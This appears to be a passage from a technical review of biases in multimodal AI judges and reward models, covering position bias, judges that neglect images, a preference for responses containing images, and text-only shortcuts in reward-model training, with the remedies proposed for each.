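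Huang and colleagues found one measurement of position bias in earlier work on image editing. It covered a single judge and appeared in the appendix of a paper on the reward model EditReward. Another benchmark randomised the order but did not measure its effect.

Two further works measure position bias in judging text answers about an image. *Flex-Judge* (2025) reports that its judge FLEX-Omni-7B favoured the first answer more often than people did, and that people often chose a tie. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) measures how consistent verdicts are when the order of the answers is swapped, using VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. There are therefore at least four measurements, two on edited images and two on answers about images, besides some studies of narrow domains such as charts.

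The rates for edited images fall within the range for text, but the judges and tasks differ too much to tell whether images make position bias stronger or weaker.

### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model needs only one extra number to describe position bias. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p, and the function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. With an order term b,

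log-odds that the first response wins = quality of first − quality of second + b.

The judge favours the first position when b is positive and the second when b is negative. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, and the judge has b = −1.

- If A comes first, its log-odds are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it wins with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378.
- If A comes second, B's log-odds are −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. B wins with probability 0.182, and A with probability 0.818.

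An unbiased judge would pick A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622. Averaging A's probabilities in the two orders gives 0.598, which is too low. Averaging A's log-odds instead gives (−0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.5, the true difference, because b is added in one order and subtracted in the other, so it cancels.

The average of the probabilities still gives the right winner, but it understates the margin, increasingly so as the bias grows. With b = −3, the same answer A would win 7.6% of the time when shown first and 97.1% when shown second, for an average of 52.3%. Two judges that rate quality identically can therefore produce different win rates even after an evaluator has balanced the order.

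Judging a pair in only one order isn't enough to estimate quality, because the result combines quality with position bias. If the log-odds for A are −0.5 when A is shown first, A could be the better answer with a judge biased against the first position (0.5 − 1), or equally the worse answer with an unbiased judge (−0.5 + 0).

Zhang, Meng and colleagues use this model with a third option for ties. In the units used here, they estimate b at about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The uncertainty range for DeepSeek includes zero, but DeepSeek favoured the second position 68 to 38. If it had no bias, a split this uneven would arise about once in 200 tests, so a slight bias is likely.

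Even the middle value can distort a leaderboard. If GPT-4o-mini compares a new system with an equally good baseline, and the baseline always comes first, the new system would win about 76% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie.

The model also explains why position bias affects close pairs most, without using Shi and colleagues' quality measure. With b = −1 and two equally good answers, moving an answer from first to second place raises its chance of winning from 27% to 73%. If that answer is better by 3, the same move raises its chance from 88% to 98%.

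The model's main weakness is that it gives each judge a single position bias, b. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of this bias can change with the task, so a value of b estimated on summaries may be wrong for images or code. Most judges also return a letter instead of a probability, so evaluators need many swapped pairs to estimate b.

### Remedies and their costs

Randomising the order of each pair needs no extra calls to the judge, and over many pairs it stops position bias from favouring either system. Individual verdicts are still just as biased, and the win rate is still the average of the probabilities for the two orders, 0.598 in the example.

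Zheng and colleagues preferred to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and declare a winner only if both verdicts agree. Any other result counts as a tie. This *swap-and-tie* rule doubles the number of calls and can discard most of the data. Under it, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict would stand on at most 92 of the 1,000 summary pairs. Huang and colleagues write that the rule "filters rather than resolves" the instability. They describe a more lenient version that also accepts a winner if the other order gave a tie. This version keeps more pairs but still can't settle those with opposite winners.

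The reported win rate then depends on how ties are counted. In the example with b = −1, if the two verdicts are independent given the order, A wins in both orders 31% of the time, B wins in both 11% of the time, and the remaining 58% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 0.598 again. Dropping the ties gives A 73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 62% under an unbiased judge. A benchmark that uses swap-and-tie should therefore publish its tie rate and its method of counting ties.

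*Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tries to make the two answers easier to compare. Its system, PORTIA, cuts both answers at sentence boundaries into the same number of segments, roughly equal in length. It then alternates the segments in the prompt, with the first part of A followed by the first part of B, then the second part of A, and so on. The judge sees this prompt in both orders. If its verdicts disagree, PORTIA cuts the answers again so that matching segments share as many words as possible, and the judge repeats the comparison in both orders. Each pair therefore needs two to four calls and may still end without a verdict.

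Li and colleagues tested PORTIA with six judges on 11,520 pairs of answers. When the judges were asked directly which answer was better, PORTIA raised consistency from 28.3% to 83.3% for Claude 2 and from 93.4% to 97.0% for GPT-4. When the judges had to mark their preference on a scale between the two answers, Qwen's consistency rose only from 8.1% to 9.4%. GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed with GPT-4 on 88% of verdicts at less than a tenth of the cost.

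Some of this gain may come from the second attempt. A judge that flips a coin picks the same winner in both orders half the time, and if it gets another attempt after each inconsistent result, it reaches 75% without judging any better. The second attempt can't explain all of Claude 2's gain, because its consistency would have reached only about 49% if second attempts had succeeded at the original rate of 28.3%. Still, a fairer baseline would have given the unmodified judge two attempts. PORTIA also depends on sentences, so it cannot align two generated images, and it does not split very short answers.

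Pointwise scoring removes the order and needs only one call per response, but it relies on absolute scores, which can miss small differences. Li and colleagues asked for scores on three numerical ranges and found that the results did not convert neatly from one range to another. Scores can also change when the same question is repeated. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most stable judge under swaps in the test by Huang and colleagues, but its pointwise ratings on a ten-point scale changed by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on average when they repeated a question. For Kimi K2.5 the change was only about 0.2 points, so the downside of switching to pointwise scoring depends heavily on the judge.

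Adding examples to the prompt can also help. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by showing it three sample judgments, but the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive. They kept the version without examples because they could not tell whether the examples introduced new biases.

Developers who can train the judge can also show it every training pair in both orders and reward it only when it picks the right response both times. This requires reliable labels, access to the model's weights and two verdicts per pair during training, but the finished judge needs only one call if the training works. Ordinary fine-tuning is not enough, since the judge in *JudgeLM* (2023) still preferred the first answer afterwards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the drawbacks of using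 AI models to label training data. If the labelling judge sees responses in random order, its bias mostly adds noise to the labels, but if one model's responses always come second, a reward model trained on those labels can learn to prefer that model's style, even though it scores each response alone.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

Rewarding a judge for choosing the same response in both orders would not be enough, because its choices can be consistent for a bad reason. A judge that always picks the longer response has a position consistency of 100% whenever the lengths differ. In the park-bench case, it would choose the answer with the invented name in both orders if that answer were longer.

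Evaluators therefore also measure *consistent accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right response in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses this as its standard score. Here are two invented judges, each tested on 100 pairs without ties:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 40 |
| Verdict depends on order | 20 | 0 |
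| Position consistency | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy averaged over both orders | 70% | 60% |
| Consistent accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Judge 2 is more consistent than Judge 1 but wrong more often. A remedy that turned Judge 1 into Judge 2 would raise consistency by 20 points, but only by making every unstable verdict wrong in both orders. Average accuracy would fall while consistent accuracy stayed the same, so evaluators need both measures.

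*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates bias from ordinary error by counting a changed verdict as bias only if the judge was right before the change. This measures how often bias makes a correct verdict wrong, but it leaves out pairs where the judge was wrong at first and the order also affected its verdict.

A swap test can show that a judge is unreliable, but a judge that passes still needs checking against human labels, because consistency and accuracy only sometimes go together. *ParaPairAudioBench* ranked its judges in the same order by overall accuracy, consistency and consistent accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that the rankings differed for image editing. Kimi K2.5 came first of five on their measure of agreement with people but third for stability under swaps, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most stable.

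## Judges that do not use the image

A judge can pass every swap test without using the image, because it can apply the same text-based preference in both orders. In the park-bench case, three failures could lead a judge to favor the invented name. It might choose based on the answers' wording alone. It might give the invented name a high score even if the photograph were missing or showed something else. Or it might misread the photograph and report an inscription that isn't there. These failures need different tests, and a judge that passes one test can fail another.

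### Verdicts that barely need the image

Zou and colleagues removed the image from the judge's input and measured how much accuracy fell. Their *image reliance score* is

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image,

where both accuracies come from the same pairs. They tested six judges on two benchmarks. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, for example, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.45% of the pairs with the image and 65.46% without it, so its score was 0.99 points. The table gives all the scores in percentage points.

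| Judge | Score on MLLM-as-a-Judge | Score on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.89 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −0.13 | 1.88 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −1.01 | 2.52 |

No judge gained as much as 5 points from the image on either benchmark, and two did slightly worse with it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The gains were also small within each type of source material.

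Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images", a stronger claim than these scores support. The image reliance score measures the net change in accuracy, so verdicts that the image corrects are offset by those it makes wrong. Suppose the image changes a judge's verdict on 200 of 1,000 pairs, correcting 105 and making 95 wrong. The score would be 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, and so indistinguishable from zero even though the image changed a fifth of the verdicts. Evaluators should therefore report how many verdicts changed as well as the change in accuracy.

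The benchmark can also cause a low score. If people usually preferred the better-written answer, a judge or a person could often identify it without the image. Asking people to judge the same pairs without the image would show how much of the 65% accuracy comes from clues in the text.

Variation in the scores suggests that judges rely on the text when they can. Zou and colleagues split the pairs by whether people preferred the more or the less informative answer. Every judge had a higher image reliance score on the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, and where choosing by detail is therefore wrong. The researchers call the tendency to favour more detailed answers informativeness bias. Only 32% of the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge are ones where people preferred the less informative answer, so the overall score mostly reflects pairs on which the text already favours the right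 answer.

### Missing and mismatched images

A judge that has no image can't check a response's claims about the image, so it should lower its score or decline to give one. *MM-JudgeBias* tests for this with pointwise grading on a scale from 1 to 10. Its 1,804 samples use images from 29 existing benchmarks, including photographs, documents, charts and exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new questions for each image, and human reviewers chose the best one and rejected any that a model could answer without the image. Three models of varying strength wrote the responses.

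Each judge scores the same response twice, first with the original question and image, and then after the researchers have changed the question, the image or both. They use nine kinds of change, with about 200 samples for each. Five remove or contradict evidence that the judge needs, so the score should fall. The other four should not affect the score.

If y is the first score and ŷ the second, the two measures are

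Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), leaving out responses with y = 1,

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

*Bias-Deviation* applies to the five changes that should lower the score. It measures the fall as a share of the largest possible fall. If a response scores 9 with its image and 8 with a black one, the score fell by 1 point out of a possible 8, so the deviation is 0.125. A fall to 1 gives a deviation of 1, and a rise counts as 0. *Bias-Conformity* applies to the four harmless changes and is 1 when the score stays the same. A change from 9 to 8 gives a conformity of 0.875.

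The researchers tested 26 models, four of them both with and without extended reasoning. These are the averages over all 30 configurations:

| Change | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the original | Deviation | 0.287 |
| Empty question | Deviation | 0.317 |
| Black image and empty question | Deviation | 0.547 |
| Image from another sample | Deviation | 0.516 |
| Question from another sample | Deviation | 0.976 |
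| Description of the image added to the question | Conformity | 0.856 |
| Irrelevant image added to a text-only question | Conformity | 0.905 |
| Image rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered | Conformity | 0.835 |
| Words from the question printed on the image | Conformity | 0.874 |

Judges almost always gave a very low score when the question came from another sample, but reacted only about half as strongly when the image came from another sample. A judge can detect a mismatched question by comparing its text with the response, but it has to compare the response with the image to detect a mismatched image.

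Neither measure subtracts random variation. Across repeated runs, the variance of a judge's scores averaged 0.8. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two scores for the same input would differ by about one point on average. For a response rated 9, chance alone would give a deviation of about 0.06 and a conformity of about 0.87. The conformity averages are close to 0.87, so they provide little evidence that harmless changes sway judges. The deviation averages are well above the 0.06 expected from chance.

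The averages hide large differences between judges:

| Judge | Black image | Image from another sample | Question from another sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.291 | 0.809 | 0.981 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 |

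Gemini 3 Pro nearly always penalised a response when the image was black, while GPT-5.1 usually lowered the score little or not at all. GPT-4.1 mini's deviation of 0.049 could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was good at rejecting a wrong image but poor at reacting to a black one, perhaps because a black image contains nothing that contradicts the response. All these models have newer successors, but newer models do not always do better on these image tests. GPT-5.1 is more recent than o3 and did worse on both.

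In one of the benchmark's examples, the question asks for a sum of numbers along a spiral in the image. GPT-5.1 gave the response 10 out of 10 both with the original image and with a black one. With the black image, it still wrote that the spiral in the image confirmed the order of the numbers.

In another example, the question was about the budget in a financial report, but the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. This time the judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, wrote that the picture was unrelated but that this did not affect the task, and it approved the calculation. Checking only whether the judge could describe the picture would not have revealed this failure.

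A perfect judge need not reach a deviation of 1 on every sample. In one sample, the question is whether a logistics building is more likely to have brick or metal walls, and the response is that warehouses usually have metal cladding. That argument has some merit even without the image. When the question is empty, the judge can still check some responses against the image, such as one that gives the size on a shirt's tag. The average of 0.317 for empty questions is therefore weaker evidence of failure than the results for images.

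The benchmark also has no human scores. It compares each judge only with itself, so a high deviation shows that the judge reacted to the change, but not that its first score was right. Conformity can also mislead, because a judge that gives every response an 8 would get a perfect 1. LLaVA-Critic-72B had the highest conformity on three of the four harmless changes, but its deviation on black images was only 0.147.

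Bigger models and more reasoning did not reliably help. LLaVA-Critic-7B, with a deviation of 0.238, reacted more strongly to black images than the 72B version. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.539 to 0.680, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.177, compared with 0.336 for the version without it.

### Letting judges abstain

The test makes the judge give a number even though the image it needs is missing, so a poor result might only mean that the judge had no way to decline. *MM-JudgeBias* therefore repeated the test with three judges and let them answer "N/A". The table shows how often each judge did so.

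| Change | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Image from another sample | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Empty question | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Black image and empty question | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |

The researchers recalculated the deviation without these abstentions. The overall results changed little, which they take as support for the original test. But leaving out abstentions discards the cases in which the judge did the right thing, so it is fairer to count each one as a full deviation of 1.

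The objection holds when both the question and the image are missing, but not when only the image is replaced with a black one. In the first case, GPT-5 mini's deviation rises from 0.337 in the original test to about 0.89, so its poor original result came largely from having to give a number. With a black image alone, its deviation rises only from 0.111 to about 0.20. Qwen3-VL reaches about 0.30 on black images and LLaVA-Critic about 0.19. All three judges still gave most of these responses a number, usually one close to the original score.

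The wording of the new prompt may explain part of the difference. It allowed "N/A" when a response could not be properly evaluated, such as when the instruction or response was unclear or nonsensical, but it did not mention missing images. A prompt that mentioned them might produce more abstentions.

### Telling the judge to look

The researchers also tried two prompts that direct the judge to the image. One tells it to examine the image, the question and the response before writing. The other also makes it split the question into separate requirements, decide which depend on the image, and check each one.

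The detailed steps helped both models more than the simple instruction did. GPT-5 mini's deviation on black images rose from 0.111 with the original prompt to 0.225 with the simple instruction and 0.372 with the detailed steps. LLaVA-Critic-7B's deviation fell from 0.238 to 0.172 with the simple instruction but rose to 0.453 with the detailed steps. Even with the detailed steps, both models were far below the 0.912 that Gemini 3 Pro reached with the original prompt.

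The detailed steps also made GPT-5 mini worse at penalising a response to a different question, lowering its deviation from 0.995 to 0.852. Its average conformity fell from 0.916 to 0.889, so its scores changed more when they should have stayed the same. A separate prompt that only explained what each score from 1 to 10 means made little difference overall, so confusion about the scale is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

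### False details in fluent answers

In practice, graders rarely see black squares or elephants, which are easy to spot. More often, a response describes the right image but gets a detail wrong. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* defines *perceptual judgment bias* as a failure to score such a response below a correct one, so a tie counts as a failure.

To measure it, the researchers made counterfactual responses by having a model change a visual detail in a correct response, such as a colour, a number or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. For example, the correct response to a photograph of birds might be "Two birds are on the wire and one is flying, so there are three." A version with only a visual error could be "Three birds are on the wire and one is flying, so there are four." Its arithmetic is sound, so a judge has to use the photograph to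 reject it. The researchers also made a third version that added faulty reasoning to the visual error, such as "Three birds are on the wire and one is flying, so there are five."

Untrained judges distinguished the correct response from the version with errors in both reasoning and visual detail more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual detail was wrong, so part of their success on the easier comparison came from spotting bad reasoning in the text.

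The researchers then asked each judge the visual question directly, to find out whether it had misread the image. If it answered wrongly, they attributed the grading error to poor perception. If it answered correctly but had failed to prefer the correct response, they attributed the error to *response anchoring*, meaning that the judge followed the response's description of the image.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors from poor perception | Errors from response anchoring |
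|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of their errors, the untrained judges had answered the visual question correctly, as in the park-bench case. This share is approximate, because a judge can answer a question correctly by luck or without having detected the detail that the researchers changed. Still, it suggests that better visual perception would not be enough to make a model a reliable judge.

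### Training with a ranking reward

The team used 3,000 sets of these responses to train judges by reinforcement learning. The judge ranks the correct response, the one with a visual error and the one with both errors. Its reward equals the share of the three possible pairs that it puts in the right order:

- 1 if all three pairs are in order
- 2/3 if one pair is reversed
- 1/3 if two pairs are reversed
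- 0 if the whole ranking is reversed, or if the judge does not follow the required output format

This reward needs no new human labels, because the researchers know which errors they introduced. However, the reward depends only modestly on use of the image. A judge that recognises bad reasoning but ignores the image would always put the response with both errors last and guess between the other two. Its reward would be 1 half the time and 2/3 the other half, averaging 5/6. Only the remaining sixth depends on checking the visual detail. The training algorithm compares several verdicts on the same input, so even this small difference can push the judge towards using the image.

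Training raised Flex-Judge's accuracy on the visual-error test from 76.6% to 85.7% and nearly halved its errors from response anchoring. The researchers also tested two trained judges on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Pairwise accuracy without ties | Distance from human rankings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 0.404 | 62.3% | 0.517 |
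| After training | 0.466 | 64.5% | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.419 | 66.3% | 0.498 |
| After training | 0.457 | 69.1% | 0.444 |

The paper describes some of these gains as 11% or 15%, but those are relative changes. Pairwise accuracy rose by two or three percentage points.

Its claim that the trained judges match GPT-4o at scoring single responses is doubtful. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.439 is the plain average of its results on 14 datasets. The figures given for the trained judges are higher than their plain averages, which are 0.350 for Flex-Judge and 0.381 for Qwen3-VL. Before training, these averages were 0.303 and 0.356, so training still helped, but both judges remain behind GPT-4o.

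Ordinary preference pairs can produce about 70% of the gain on this benchmark without counterfactual responses. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training samples for each version, the researchers trained Flex-Judge on ordinary pairs, which raised its correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Using counterfactual responses instead raised it to 0.458, and adding the ranking reward raised it to 0.476.

This comparison covers general agreement with people, so the counterfactual responses may matter more for catching visual errors. But the visual-error test used the same kind of edited responses as the training data. If the editing model left traces in the wording, the judge could have learned to recognise them. Running the trained judge on the test without the images would help to show whether it did. If it still preferred the correct responses well over half the time, it would be relying at least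 partly on the text.

### Favouring responses that contain images

Judges can neglect the image in a question and still favour a response because it contains an image. Both are forms of *modality bias*, which means relying on or favouring one kind of content more than its evidence warrants.

The reasoning task in the benchmark by Hu and colleagues can be used to measure this preference. Models can produce images as part of their reasoning in this task, and in 297 of the 1,000 pairs, one response contains text and images and the other only text. The correct response is the one with a right answer and sound reasoning. It is the response with images in 144 of these pairs and the text-only response in 153.

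A judge with no preference for either format should be about equally accurate in both groups. The last column below shows the estimated share of cases in which each judge would choose the response with images if that response were correct half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy when the correct response has images | Accuracy when it is text only | Chooses the response with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 70% | 58% |
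| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 53% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 39% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 18% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 12% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43% | 43% | 50% |

Five of these six judges favour responses with images. GPT-4.1 does so strongly enough that its average accuracy across the two groups is 49%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy is not much better when both responses have the same format, ranging from 50% to 59%. A preference for images can more easily decide the verdict when a judge can hardly tell good reasoning from bad, just as position bias has the most effect on close pairs.

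GPT-5 shows more clearly how bias can override a judge's ability to pick the correct response. It chose correctly 76–80% of the time when both responses were text only, but only 39% of the time when the correct response was text only and the flawed one contained images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows no preference for images, but it is less accurate than chance.

These figures don't prove that the images cause the preference. Responses with images may also be longer, show more steps or come from different models. An evaluator could test this by deleting only the images from a response and rerunning the judge. Until someone does, developers should be careful when comparing a model that adds images with one that answers only in text. With GPT-5 as the judge, the model that adds images would win about three quarters of the comparisons on pairs like these, even if both models were right equally often.

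## Text-only shortcuts learned in reward-model training

A reward model can learn to neglect the image during training, because the wording of the responses may predict which one is labelled as preferred. Relying on this pattern, called a *text-only shortcut*, lowers the training loss without using the image, but fails on data where the wording and the label are related differently.

### Why wording is easier to learn from

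Both responses in a preference pair come with the same image, so the image alone can't show which response is better. To use the image, the reward model has to compare each response with it, but the model can learn cues in the wording without making that comparison. If rejected responses tend to contain more descriptive asides, the model can lower its loss by giving lower scores to responses with more asides.

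Once the model has learned such a cue, further training does little to make it use the image, because training adjusts the model only weakly on pairs it already ranks correctly. If a cue in the wording alone puts the preferred response 4 points ahead, the adjustment is about 28 times weaker than if the two scores were equal.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, add that images contain far more fine detail than text, which makes visual features harder to learn. They tested this by letting models divide each image into more patches. Accuracy on unfamiliar data generally rose modestly, except in the model that already generalised best.

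### Traces in the POVID data

The POVID dataset has an especially strong shortcut. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, built it from 17,000 image prompts, each with an existing reference answer. They used that answer as the preferred response and had GPT-4V insert plausible errors into it to make the rejected one.

In one example, the image shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the rejected description adds fishing poles. In another, the question is whether a person is standing next to water, and the rejected response puts the person in a snowy field and mentions distant buildings.

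The labels are right, and a reader without the image couldn't know that the fishing poles are invented. But Li and colleagues found that the rejected responses, which GPT-4V produced by rewriting, often contain descriptive details that the question doesn't call for, like the distant buildings. A reward model can learn to penalise these details without checking them against the image. In the park-bench case, it might reject the invented name as an unnecessary detail, but it would then also reject a name that really was inscribed on the bench.

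Despite this flaw, the data is useful for some purposes. When Zhou and colleagues trained a vision-language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, the share of its captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 66.8% to 39.6%.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Li and colleagues trained reward models on POVID, VLFeedback and RLHF-V. VLFeedback has 79,258 training prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4V supplied the preferences. RLHF-V has 5,265 training prompts, and people made the preferred responses by correcting a model's errors. The researchers started each reward model from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model from 2024, and did not update the part that processes images. They then tested each one on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

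| Training data | Accuracy on VLFeedback | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the dataset used in training and 68.1% on the other datasets. The model trained on POVID made no errors on POVID's 400 test pairs but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V.

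The amount of training data explains little of this. The model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts, which give at most 18,000 pairs, averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, while the model trained on POVID's 16,336 pairs averaged 53.9%.

When the researchers removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.2 points on average, and the text-only model got all but two of the POVID test pairs right. When they removed the images only for testing, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so even models trained with images could do nearly as well on familiar data from the wording alone. Length was only a small part of the shortcut, since text-only accuracy stayed high on test sets balanced for length.

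The 23-point drop on unfamiliar data may not come entirely from shortcuts. Li and colleagues assume that the labels in all three datasets favor faithful and helpful responses, but the labels come from different sources, which may weigh these qualities differently. Even a model that used every image perfectly could lose accuracy when the labeling standard changed.

A reward model can sometimes judge a response correctly from its wording alone, because bad arithmetic or unsafe advice can be wrong whatever the image shows. In their BaseReward experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model only on Olmo-2, a text-only preference dataset. It scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, ahead of models trained on two datasets with images, RLAIF-V (65.3%) and MMPR (69.8%). But it scored 57.6% on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, where the image matters most, while the other two scored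 above 92%. *MSRL* (2026) also trains its graders on plentiful text preferences, then on a smaller amount of data with images.

### Shortcut-failure degradation

To link the shortcuts to the errors on unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues used the text-only model to divide each unfamiliar test set into the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong. They then measured the accuracy of the standard model, which sees the images, on each part:

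shortcut-failure degradation = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong.

For example, if the standard model scores 85% on the first part and 45% on the second, the degradation is 40 points. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, the degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

This shows that the two models tend to fail on the same pairs, but not that the standard model fails because it follows the wording. Wrong labels in the test set can produce the same pattern. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, and two models each identify the truly better response 90% of the time, with independent errors. The text-only model agrees with 740 labels, and the standard model agrees with 650 of those, or 88%. The text-only model disagrees with the other 260 labels, most of which are wrong, and the standard model agrees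 with only 90 of those, or 35%. The degradation is 53 points, although neither model influenced the other and the standard model may have used every image. Pairs that are hard for any model have a similar but weaker effect.

A more direct test of the cause would be to remove the images from the standard model's input on unfamiliar data and count how many verdicts change. Li and colleagues report the effect of removing images, but only for familiar data. Their remedy gives stronger evidence because it changes how much the model can gain from the wording, and they then measure the effect on accuracy.

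### Training with a text-only twin

If wording is enough to predict some labels, those pairs teach the model little about images. Training should therefore rely more on pairs where wording fails. To find them, Li and colleagues train two reward models side by side from the same starting point. The main model sees the images, and its twin sees only the text. Each pair then gets the weight

weight = twin's loss / (main model's loss + twin's loss),

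and the main model trains on its usual loss multiplied by this weight. The algorithm treats the weight as a fixed number at each step, so the main model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight. After training, developers discard the twin, so the finished reward model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

Suppose the main model's loss on a pair is 0.2 and the twin's is 1.8. The main model gives the labelled choice a probability of 82%, and the twin gives it only 17%. The weight is 1.8 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.9. On another pair, the main model's loss is also 0.2, but the twin's is 0.05 because the answer can be predicted from the wording. The weight is 0.05 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.2, so the first pair counts four and a half times as much as the second.

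The weight depends on the ratio of the losses rather than their size. A pair that both models predict equally well gets a weight of 0.5, however obvious the clue in its wording. The method discounts the pair only once the twin predicts it better than the main model does. The main model then learns the clue more slowly, which tends to increase the twin's advantage.

Li and colleagues also derive that, for fully trained models, the weight is about 1 / (2 − ρ). The text leaves some uncertainty, and ρ is the share of it that the image removes. The weight is therefore 0.5 when the image removes none of it and 1 when the image removes all of it. This derivation supports giving more weight to pairs that need the image, but it doesn't cover weights below 0.5, such as the 0.2 above. Those arise only when the main model does worse on a pair than its twin, which has less information.

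Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations. The gain on unfamiliar data was 10.4 points for the 8B model, 6.8 for the 4B version and 6.4 for the 2B version. These results suggest that shortcuts caused a substantial part of the original drop, although reweighting may also have changed what the models learned in other ways.

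### What happens to mislabelled pairs

Wording can fail to predict a label because the image is needed, or because the label is wrong. The twin has a high loss in both cases. What happens to a mislabelled pair depends on the main model's loss as well, as these invented examples show:

| Pair | Main model's loss | Twin's loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, image needed, main model uses it | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
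| Right label, wording gives it away | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wrong label, wording shows the better response | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| Wrong label, only the image shows the better response | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

The formula partly protects against wrong labels, because a main model that predicts the opposite of a wrong label has a high loss, which lowers the pair's weight. The last pair in the table therefore gets little weight. But the third pair gets two and a half times the weight of the correctly labelled pair above it, whereas ordinary training would weight them equally. The third pair also gets the same weight as a correctly labelled pair that both models get wrong because of misleading wording, which is the kind of pair the main model most needs to learn from.

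The protection disappears if the main model memorises a wrong label from details of the image. Its loss could then fall to 0.2 while the twin's stays at 1.8, and the weight would rise to 0.9. Li and colleagues went through the training data only once, which limits memorisation. They didn't test the method with deliberately flipped labels, so it is unknown how much label noise it can tolerate.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

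Li and colleagues also tested whether the reweighted models choose better responses. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. GPT-4o then graded the chosen responses on three benchmarks. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests for hallucinations.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
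|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

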